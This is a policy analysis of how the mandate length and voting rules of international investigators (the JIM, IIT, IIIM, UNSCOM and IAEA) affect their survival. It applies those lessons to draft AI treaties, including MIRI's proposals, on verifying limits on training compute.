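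The bigger loss is in authority. Security Council Report writes that some Council members seem to feel the team carries less weight than a body with a Council mandate, and suggests that it admit more countries and explain how it works. North Korea has called the team's activities "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). North Korea would probably reject any monitor, but others can accept its complaint more easily when the team is drawn entirely from one side of the dispute. The governments that wanted to replace the JIM were better placed because they could turn to the OPCW.

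### Syria and Yemen: renewal by majority

The UN Human Rights Council has 47 elected members and decides by simple majority, with no vetoes. In 2011 it set up a Commission of Inquiry on Syria to investigate human rights violations and, where possible, identify those responsible. The commission names perpetrators under a mandate that expires, as the JIM did, but the commission is still at work. The council renewed its mandate again in early 2026.

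If Russia had held a veto in Geneva, it would very probably have ended the commission long before Assad fell, as it ended the JIM. Syria's allies there had to persuade a majority, and they failed.

States also altered the commission's mandate when they extended it in 2026. The commission will now advise Syria's transitional government on conducting investigations and on transitional justice, meaning the ways a country deals with past abuses. In a statement published by TIMEP, a Middle East research institute, 94 organisations welcomed the renewal but accepted the advisory role only if it does not "restrict, limit or replace" the commission's investigations.

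Every Casualty Counts, a signatory that records the victims of armed violence, explained the worry in *Why mandate independence matters*. A body that advises a government it is also investigating has a conflict of interest, which defence lawyers could later use to attack its evidence. The danger is real because the commission has reported on violence under the new authorities, on the coast and in the southern city of Sweida, as well as on Assad's crimes. A government that wants gentler treatment may do better to offer the investigators a useful extra task than to oppose their renewal.

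Syria's foreign ministry promised the commission access to the whole country, which Assad had never given. An advisory role may encourage the government to keep that promise, and nobody writing a mandate in 2011 could have foreseen a government that wanted advice. Supporters of regular renewal can fairly cite this as an example of states adjusting a mandate to new conditions.

The Human Rights Council's group of experts on Yemen had the same kind of mandate and faced the same voting rule, but it closed after opponents of renewal outvoted supporters in October 2021. The Council had created it in 2017 to examine abuses by all sides in the war, including the Saudi-led coalition. Human Rights Watch argues in *Independent Monitoring Critical for Syria’s Transition* that scrutiny of Yemen "proved difficult to restore" after the group closed and that violations continued.

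Both inquiries were subject to the same voting rule, so the rule cannot explain why one survived and the other ended. Political support is the likelier reason. Assad's government had few supporters among the Council's members, whereas Saudi Arabia and its partners had many. To block renewal by majority vote, an accused government must win over many other governments. This is much harder than relying on one ally with a veto, but a rich and well-connected government can do it.

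An open-ended mandate might not have saved the Yemen group. The group's opponents had more votes than its supporters, so they could have passed a motion to close it. Some of them might have refused, because ending an investigation looks worse than declining to extend one, but a single vote doesn't show how many would have changed sides.

### An evidence archive that no veto could reach

The General Assembly created the IIIM in December 2016 through resolution 71/248. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) lists it among the main steps the Assembly has taken over the past decade on issues where the Security Council faced vetoes. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and the IIIM's mandate has no end date.

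The IIIM's staff collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria, preserve it and share it with prosecutors. In a December 2025 update, *Statement by Mr. Robert Petit* (Petit, 2025), the head of the IIIM reported that it had received more than 530 requests for assistance and supported 256 investigations. One of those was the French case against Assad and others over chemical attacks in 2013. As with the IIT, the government in Damascus kept the investigators out until December 2024. They flew in within 48 hours of being invited, eight years to the day after the Assembly had created their office.

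The IIIM is also preparing a file on the sarin attacks of March and April 2017, including the attack on Khan Shaykhun, on which the JIM had already reported. The JIM blamed the Syrian government for that attack but named no officer or unit, whereas the IIIM is looking for the individuals who are criminally responsible. Its staff have interviewed more victims, doctors and first responders, and they work to the standard of criminal courts, which is higher than the JIM's. The JIM could not have reopened the case after it closed, and neither could the IIT.

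The IIIM's survival is weaker evidence for standing mandates than it first seems, because governments have less reason to attack it. It cannot indict anyone, and it keeps most of its reports confidential. It finished a study of torture in Assad's prisons in June 2024 but did not publish a redacted English version until that December. An investigator that publicly accused a government every year might have faced a serious attempt to close it.

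### When a veto protects the investigator

The Security Council's voting rule also applies to ending measures the Council adopted earlier. An open-ended resolution therefore stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any permanent member can block that vote. The legal scholar David Caron named this the "reverse veto" in 1993, according to Galbraith's *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015).

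The same voting rule therefore makes a mandate with an end date easier to stop than an open-ended one. Opponents can stop the first if a single permanent member vetoes its renewal, but to end the second they need nine votes and no veto from any permanent member.

The inspectors the Council sent to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had this protection. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its mandate came from the same resolution that kept sanctions on Iraq, and Galbraith notes that the US reverse veto prevented the Council from easing those sanctions. By the late 1990s Russia, China and France had become critical of UNSCOM, but none could close it.

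The reverse veto preserved UNSCOM's mandate, but Iraq could still make it useless. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, and after they left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, it did not let UNSCOM return. Nobody could use the mandate during the year before the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose inspectors entered Iraq only in November 2002.

The new commission had the opposite problem. Its mandate lasted until June 2007, more than four years after the 2003 invasion removed the government it was supposed to inspect. The older resolutions caused more contention over a longer period. No one could repeal them without American consent, so the United States was able to cite them as legal grounds for that invasion. Council members who remember this may refuse to create an open-ended body at all, and Galbraith observes that the difficulty of undoing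 resolutions can make members wary of passing them.

### The Iran snapback

Negotiators deliberately used the reverse veto in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran would limit its nuclear programme and the Security Council would lift its sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231 addressed this by changing what would happen if the Council could not agree.

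Under a mechanism diplomats called snapback, any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another had significantly failed to keep its commitments. If the Council did not pass a resolution within 30 days of the notice to keep the sanctions lifted, the old ones came back automatically. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so one Western government was enough to restore the sanctions.

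France, Germany and Britain started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. According to the UnitedNations, it received four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so nobody had to veto it. Six earlier resolutions came back into force on 27 September, according to a statement by the three governments published by the German Federal Foreign Office.

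Snapback restored the sanctions on Iran, but it is less clear that it restored anyone to monitor them. The Council's expert panel on Iran was last extended in June 2015, until July 2016, and the resolution that extended it is not among the six that returned. The North Korean case exposed the same weakness, since the monitors' mandate would expire unless renewed but the sanctions would not.

The mechanism has had other problems. An automatic rule works only if states agree on who may use it, and in 2020 most of the Security Council held that the United States had lost the right to trigger the mechanism by leaving the nuclear deal two years earlier. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, published by the Arms Control Association, reports that Iran responded to the successful attempt in 2025 with plans to suspend an agreement with the IAEA.

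Caron proposed that a resolution set its own rule for ending, such as a large majority of the Council with no veto. Drafters could adapt this idea for investigators. If the JIM's mandate had continued each year unless ten of the Council's fifteen members voted to stop it, the JIM would have survived the October 2017 vote, when only Russia and Bolivia opposed renewal. Galbraith argues that the Council may lawfully hand over the power to end a resolution if there are enough safeguards against arbitrary use, and recommends a higher threshold than the Iran deal's for most purposes.

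A high threshold for ending a mandate also matters for the investigators' independence. Galbraith expects people who carry out a mandate to be attentive to any state that can end it, and more so with a trigger than with an expiry date, because the state can use a trigger at any time. If one government could close an investigation at 30 days' notice, the investigators would be under more pressure than with annual renewal. Even with a high threshold, Russia could still have vetoed the arrangement in 2015.

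### How one member stopped the WTO's appeal court

The WTO's treaty text provides for an Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. Governments could abolish it only by changing the treaty, but they fill its seats by consensus, so any one government can keep a seat empty.

After opposing the reappointment of two individual members of the WTO's Appellate Body, the United States blocked all appointments to it from 2017. US administrations of both parties had complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines, and other WTO members agreed with some of this. As members' terms ended, they were not replaced. By December 2019 only one member was left and the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals, although the text of the treaty had not changed.

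This entrenched court had no end date, but its members' terms expired and every government had to agree to each replacement. In effect, the court depended on a renewable mandate that any government could veto. As with North Korea, a group of states then created a substitute. The European Union, China and others set up an interim arrangement in 2020 for hearing appeals among themselves, which does not bind the United States.

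The OPCW is safer in this respect. If members cannot agree on a Director-General, the Conference can vote, and the Director-General and staff choose the investigators. No single government can leave the IIT unstaffed by refusing to approve appointments, though it can still withhold its dues.

### The IAEA's inspectors in Iran

The IAEA's powers are also set out in treaty text, and nobody has voted to remove them. Yet Iran has not let the agency's inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the three months before the Board of Governors met in November 2026, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant in Iran.

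By the IAEA's figures, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons need. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by mid-November they had been unable to do so for 17 months. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about in June 2025. They were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

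Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. The threats were credible because the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran also asked the agency to protect confidential information, pointing to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran did not deny that it had a duty to admit inspectors, and reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume full implementation once conditions allowed.

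At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said no technical reason prevented a visit and inspectors had long been ready to return. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that giving access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

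Grossi is right about the law, and Iran nearly concedes this in its own statement. But Najafi has a point about causes. The inspectors were about to enter a new site when the bombing started, and one of the governments now demanding access had taken part in the bombing. Iran may be using the threat of attack as a pretext to hide its uranium, or it may fear that anything inspectors learn will help someone choose targets. Outsiders cannot tell which without an inspection.

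No change to the voting rules would have kept the inspectors in Iran, but the treaty text still has some value. Iran has to argue about when it will comply and cannot claim that the mandate has expired. The agency says it could resume work at short notice, and if Iran's position changes, as Syria's did after Assad fell, no one will need to pass a new resolution first. The experts who monitored North Korea have no mandate to return to.

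### How many states it takes to stop an investigation

Legal form alone is a poor predictor of which investigators survive. Of the four renewable bodies in the table, three ended and one is still running after 15 years. The two entrenched bodies, which should be the safest, both lost the ability to do important parts of their work. The voting rule alone is no better a predictor, since a veto ended the JIM and the North Korea panel but protected UNSCOM.

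Legal form and voting rule together explain survival better than either does alone, because they determine how many states it takes to end a mandate. One permanent member of the Security Council could end the JIM or the North Korea panel by vetoing its renewal. To end a Human Rights Council inquiry, opponents had to outvote supporters, which they did for Yemen but not for Syria. Closing the IIIM would take a majority of the General Assembly, and closing the IIT would take two thirds of the votes in the OPCW's Conference. Closing UNSCOM required nine Security Council votes with no permanent member against. Opponents have not closed any of these three bodies against the wishes of its main supporters.

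The number of governments needed to block a decision also matters for every other decision an investigator depends on. The Appellate Body's existence was secure, but one government could stop appointments to it. The state that controls a territory can always close it to investigators, whatever the treaty says. UNSCOM and the IAEA lost their access this way, and the IIT spent its first five years working from outside Syria for the same reason.

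Nine bodies are too few to prove a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. They are well known largely because something dramatic happened to them. The Security Council has renewed many expert panels every year without dispute, as it did with the panels on Iran and North Korea in 2015. A full count would show that most renewals subject to a veto succeed, so these nine cases make any single vote look riskier than it is.

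The evidence also understates the harm the veto does. Security Council Report describes the "pocket veto", in which governments drop or weaken a draft because a permanent member has threatened to block it. Investigators that were never created because of such threats are missing from a table of outcomes. The risk may also be rising. In 2024 permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986, so a body that was renewed easily a decade ago might not be today.

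The effect of a rule is also hard to separate from the reasons states chose it. States may give secure mandates to investigators who already have wide support or threaten few states. The IIIM may have survived because of its discretion as much as because of its open-ended mandate.

The most reliable evidence comes from comparisons in which little else varied. On North Korea, Russia could end the panel by vetoing its renewal, but it could not end the sanctions, which did not need renewal. Twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members supported the last attempt to extend the JIM, and thirteen supported the North Korea panel, so both would have survived even if renewal had required four fifths of the votes. A veto over renewal can therefore close an investigation that nearly every voting member wants to continue. Removing the veto is not always enough to save an investigation, however, since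 the Yemen group was defeated by an ordinary majority.

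## What draft AI treaties say about who investigates and for how long

No agreement in force lets an international body investigate who broke a rule on developing advanced AI. The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provides for no international inspectors. Only drafts by researchers set out detailed investigative powers, and no government has adopted any of these drafts. The fullest draft would create a permanent technical body, but the United States and China could each block an investigation of their own conduct.

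### Diplomacy in late 2026

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his suggestion that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

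Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted governments to cooperate on AI guardrails through two UN bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence. Neither body is an inspectorate, so governments would still have to decide who appoints the overseers, what they may inspect and how long their mandate lasts.

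Guterres said in September that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The same month, President Trump had a group of executives sign an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), focused mainly on self-regulation.

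Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed.

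Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In September the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a channel of this kind as an early step toward a treaty. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Under its plan, the two governments would also tell each other about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would then test verification methods together while negotiating limits, and turn the results into a binding agreement that other countries could join.

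### Identifying who trained a prohibited model

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) published an example of the final agreement, with a commentary, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

The agreement limits training runs, the computations that set a model's parameters, by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they use. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit slightly below what developers had used for some models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.

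Attribution would mean finding out which company or government carried out an illegal training run. In one respect this would be easier than attributing a chemical attack, because each member must prevent illegal training anywhere in its jurisdiction. A state would therefore probably be in breach if a company carried out an illegal run on its territory, even without the government's knowledge. Investigators would also not have to prove a motive, because the text presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

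But investigators who find the computers might not know who is using them. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their text makes each of the three states responsible for stopping its part of any prohibited research, but investigators would still have to trace who gave the orders.

Much of the evidence would come from the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Monitors there could use cameras, measure electricity consumption, and rerun some of the operator's declared work to check the declarations, so an illegal run should leave records. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find an undeclared data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that detection may become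 quite difficult below 100.

Investigators would also have little time to catch a training run in progress. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so 10,000 would need about 28 hours at the same rate per chip. Unless inspectors were already on site, they would probably arrive after the run had finished and have to search for the trained model and traces of the work.

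*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage and cautions that they depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

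### A permanent body under two governments

The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, with no end date, to track chips, monitor training and collect information about possible breaches. An Executive Council, unrelated to the OPCW's council of the same name, sits above it. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China.

The US-China council appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General. It also sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections of suspected sites. Every "proactive" decision needs consensus, and each government can veto the technical body's decisions.

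Neither government could dismiss a Director-General alone, since recall presumably needs both votes. But either could refuse a second term, so a Director-General who wants one has a reason to avoid offending the United States or China. Either could also keep the post empty by blocking every appointment, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body.

The technical body's funding is similarly vulnerable, because only council members pay into the regular budget, in shares they agree between themselves. If the shares were equal, either government could halve the body's income by not paying, which would be twice the shortfall the OPCW faced in 2026. The draft also has no rule for continuing the old budget if the two governments cannot agree on a new one.

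Under the draft's consensus rule, an ordinary training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. The rule also requires the two governments to agree before suspected cheating is investigated, so the suspected government can block an inspection. The draft is therefore much stricter with developers who declare their work than with a council member that hides it.

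### What expires and what continues

The agreement has unlimited duration. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. These emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the US-China council approves them.

Suppose someone discovers a method that needs a tenth of the usual computation, and the Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If either government withholds approval, the old limit returns after 30 days, even though the new method still exists. A government might also be able to cancel the change sooner, because the general veto over the technical body's decisions has no stated exception for emergencies.

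A limit that nobody updates would gradually permit more powerful models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run at the legal limit would reach a level of ability that once took nine times as much computation. The agreement's ban on much of the relevant research should slow this but might not stop it completely.

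Article XIV requires a review conference every three years, to which all members are invited. The agreement stays in force even if the conference fails, because it does not need to be renewed. The US-China council can amend any article by consensus, without a vote by the other members, who may only make recommendations. The United States and China could therefore agree to remove the power to investigate, which no coalition of other members could do.

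A member can leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other members may still use force to stop it from developing superintelligence. These terms are far harsher than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues concede that enforcing them would be difficult, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The draft has no provision for how the council would work if one of its two founding members left.

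### China accuses the United States

Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that an American company has trained an illegal model at an undeclared data centre in Texas. The table shows how China's complaint would proceed under Articles X and XI, assuming the council still has only two members.

| Step | Deadline | What the United States can do |
|---|---|---|
| China notifies the United States, the Director-General and the council | None | It must acknowledge the complaint |
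| The United States acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | It can do so without conceding anything |
| The United States gives a clarification | 5 days | It can deny the accusation |
| China asks the council to help settle the matter | None | It can refuse to agree to further steps |
| The council decides on a challenge inspection | None | It can block the inspection |
| Inspectors enter the site | 24 hours after approval | It can object to individual inspectors |
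| The council decides whether there was a breach | None | It can block the finding |
| The council orders monitoring, the surrender of chips or other measures | None | It can block them |

The draft sets deadlines for the American reply but not for the council. The United States could answer on the fifth day that the site only runs existing models, and the draft does not explicitly require it to attach proof. China could request a challenge inspection then or earlier. If both governments approved one, the United States would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

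Article X requires consensus for the inspection, and nothing in the articles on the council, inspections or disputes excludes an accused member from the decision. The United States could therefore block the inspection with its own vote. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead by default and the accused has no vote. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their procedure on the CWC's but do not explain this change.

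Even after an inspection, the United States could block a formal finding. The draft does not define a "proactive" decision, but the term almost certainly covers a ruling that a member broke the agreement. MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but it could hardly be neutral when one of its two members was accused. It might be fairer when another country was accused. If China accused Japan, for example, Japan would have no vote, but the United States could protect its ally as Russia protected Syria.

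China would still have some evidence. Both governments run their own verification efforts, and the technical body must give them everything it receives or produces. The draft bans interference with satellites and other remote monitoring, and offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. An engineer in Texas could give China a detailed account of the run even if the council never agreed that it had happened. Other governments would then have to judge a Chinese accusation for themselves, which international attribution is supposed to prevent.

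Article XII also lets China, like any other member, take what the draft calls Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, a member should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The US-China council reviews the action only afterwards. If that review also needs consensus, China could block a ruling that its own attack was unjustified.

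A deadlock could thus stop the investigation without stopping the use of force. That is dangerous between two nuclear powers, though it might also discourage a veto. If the company was innocent, the United States would have good reason to admit inspectors before China acted on its suspicions. The United States would also know that China could refuse its next request. These pressures would be weakest if the accusation was true and an inspection would prove it.

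### The reasons for giving each government a veto

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council mainly by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, which lead in AI. Other countries could join the council through negotiation, but the draft keeps the number small because an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to approve a change.

Another aim is for governments to give up as little autonomy as possible. They would probably insist on checking each other with their own intelligence services, and a technical body with enough spies and satellites to replace those services would be unprecedented. The body can instead make quick technical decisions, which stand unless a council member vetoes them.

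Scher and colleagues argue that consensus also makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure. A company close to a breakthrough might persuade its own government to raise the training limit, but the other government would also have to agree.

These reasons explain a veto over changes to the agreement better than a veto over inspections. The draft could require both governments to approve a looser limit while letting either one order an inspection. It already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any member's territory, which would restrict harassment. Perhaps neither government would sign a treaty that required it to admit inspectors to some of its most sensitive sites at a rival's request. But the commentary calls challenge inspections "a critical function" and says that members may fear others are cheating if there is no credible threat of detection. Letting a cheating government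 veto an inspection would make that threat much less credible.

### An agency with fifteen votes

An earlier MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets almost the same limits on AI but makes the investigators answer to a different body. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, a technical secretariat and a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council sit on the Executive Council with ten others that the conference elects for two-year terms, and no member has a veto.

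A challenge inspection needs eight votes, a majority of this council. In the Texas case, China would need seven votes besides its own. The United States could not block the inspection alone and would have to persuade seven other members to withhold their support, perhaps starting with Britain and France. An ordinary majority could also rule that a breach had occurred. The accused state could still vote and would still have to approve the inspection team, so the agency would need an agreed list of inspectors before any dispute arose.

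Under the earlier draft, all members fund the agency through compulsory contributions, on a scale based on the UN's. One government's failure to pay would do less damage than in a two-member system, although a large contributor's failure could still cause a crisis. Appointing or recalling the Director-General requires a two-thirds vote of the council, or ten votes if all 15 members take part. Here too, emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless a majority of those voting keeps them in force.

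The drafts also differ in who gathers and receives information. Under the earlier one, the agency keeps details of declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and must then give every member enough evidence to judge the case. Under the later one, the United States and China receive everything, and their officials, rather than the agency's, interview researchers. The later draft relies much more on the two governments, which might make it easier for them to accept but gives other countries less reason to trust the findings.

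Both drafts have unlimited duration, but the earlier one is harder to amend because any single member can defeat an amendment by voting against it. Under the earlier draft, a developer that reports a medium-sized training run may proceed if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency has asked for more time. The later draft requires written approval from both governments' inspectors, which prevents developers from proceeding without a response but lets either government delay legitimate work.

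### National institutes as investigators

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would rely on existing institutions. National AI safety institutes, or similar public bodies, would test models above a computing threshold during training. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, participating governments would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management.

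This arrangement could start sooner than a new agency, since the British and American institutes had already tested models together. But it gives each government's institute the leading role in judging companies in its own territory. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. In the Texas case, China would have to rely on an American body's account of an American company. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

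Scholefield and colleagues recognise the problem of mistrust and suggest that it "may be beneficial" for an international institution to carry out inspections, but they do not require this and they leave enforcement to governments. Their list of provisions is an outline, with no budget, expiry date or procedure for one country to accuse another.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scholefield and colleagues |
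|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | A technical body and the two governments' own services | An international agency, with information from members | National institutes, possibly with international inspectors |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | The United States and China, by consensus | 8 of 15 council members | Not specified |
| Who pays | Council members | All members | Not specified |
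| How long the agreement lasts | No end date | No end date | Not specified |
| When emergency changes lapse | After 30 days, unless both governments approve | After 30 days, unless a majority approves | No such power |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that an International AI Agency monitor national regulators, and that countries without a certified regulatory system be unable to import advanced chips. A government that shut out the agency might therefore lose its certificate, even if nobody could prove that an illegal training run took place. The threat would be strongest against countries that cannot make their own chips.

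Other researchers focus on detecting breaches and leave aside who should decide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals by their verification and enforcement measures, but excludes proposals that discuss institutional design. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) refers to "verification authorities", which could be a technical body with staff from certain member countries. It acknowledges that the choice of authority affects security and whether governments will accept the system.

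### An end date for the limits on AI

None of these texts requires investigators to seek a new mandate every year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, would have members meet at least annually, but the purpose of those meetings would be to review the training threshold.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers setting an end date for the limits themselves, followed by a vote on extending them. This approach is simple to verify and has precedents. But companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the final months preparing to expand, and the vote would give interested parties an obvious time to lobby. Finke recommends a fixed first period and a new organisation, founded at the start, that would specify the conditions for safe development afterwards. The organisation would have to outlast the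 first period to do this.

Finke and MIRI's researchers also disagree about how quickly a country should be able to leave. Finke proposes four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Scher and colleagues want 12 months because the departing country's chips must be removed or disabled before it leaves. Four months' notice might persuade more governments to join, but would give inspectors eight fewer months to find any chips the departing government had hidden.

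## Should AI verification powers be fixed in treaty text?

None of the draft AI treaties would make inspectors seek a new mandate every year, but negotiators would still have to decide how much of the inspectors' work to fix in the text. There is a good case for entrenching the power to investigate, but not the numbers and instruments that investigators use. A treaty can do this by putting the power in its articles and the technical details in annexes that members can change more easily.

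### Why the power should be hard to remove

The states with the most influence over an AI treaty would also be the most likely to be accused of breaching it. The United States and China lead in AI, and if either could end the investigators' mandate by refusing to renew it, an accused state could stop the investigation into itself. Russia vetoed the JIM's renewal to shield an ally, but the experts on North Korea were examining Russia's own conduct when it vetoed their panel's renewal. Under a renewable mandate, AI investigators would probably be in that panel's position from the start, examining a state that could end their work.

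*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes a related case. In 2024 American officials concluded that Russia had broken the chemical weapons ban in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation of Russia. It considered the allegations "insufficiently substantiated", according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). It also faced a legal obstacle, because the mandate of its Investigation and Identification Team covers only Syria and members would have had to vote for a new team. A general power in the treaty text would remove the need for that vote.

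Evidence of illegal training could also vanish before governments had negotiated a new mandate. MIRI's later draft sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about 12 days at the rate the draft assumes. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. But a site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Investigators would often need to reach the chips, records and staff soon after the run, because an operator can copy a trained model and erase the original within hours. Chemical weapons evidence can last much longer, and the OPCW could still examine a gas cylinder years after an attack.

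A lapse in the inspectors' mandate would do damage even if nobody cheated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave. If the inspectors lost their authority for a month and had to switch off the cameras, they would need to count the chips again and could not show what the chips had done in the meantime.

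If a treaty omits verification powers, states may be unable to add them later. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees until defectors exposed it. In 1991 the convention's members asked experts to study ways of verifying compliance, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States was concerned that cheats could still hide work at undeclared sites and that inspections might expose commercial secrets. Governments could raise the same concerns about data centres. The convention still had no formal verification system in 2024. However, some states might never have joined a convention that included inspectors, so its negotiators may have been unable to secure both inspections and those states' membership.

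### Inspectors who need no accuser

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, including who carried out the inspections. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

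Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution in 18 of 38 mechanisms (47.4 per cent), compared with 3 of 61 (4.9 per cent) for bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

The data give only moderate support for an international inspectorate. They record what states agreed to rather than what worked, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. The IIT had neutral staff, but Russia still rejected its findings. The bilateral figures help explain why MIRI's later draft, which gives control to the United States and China, relies so heavily on the two governments' own services.

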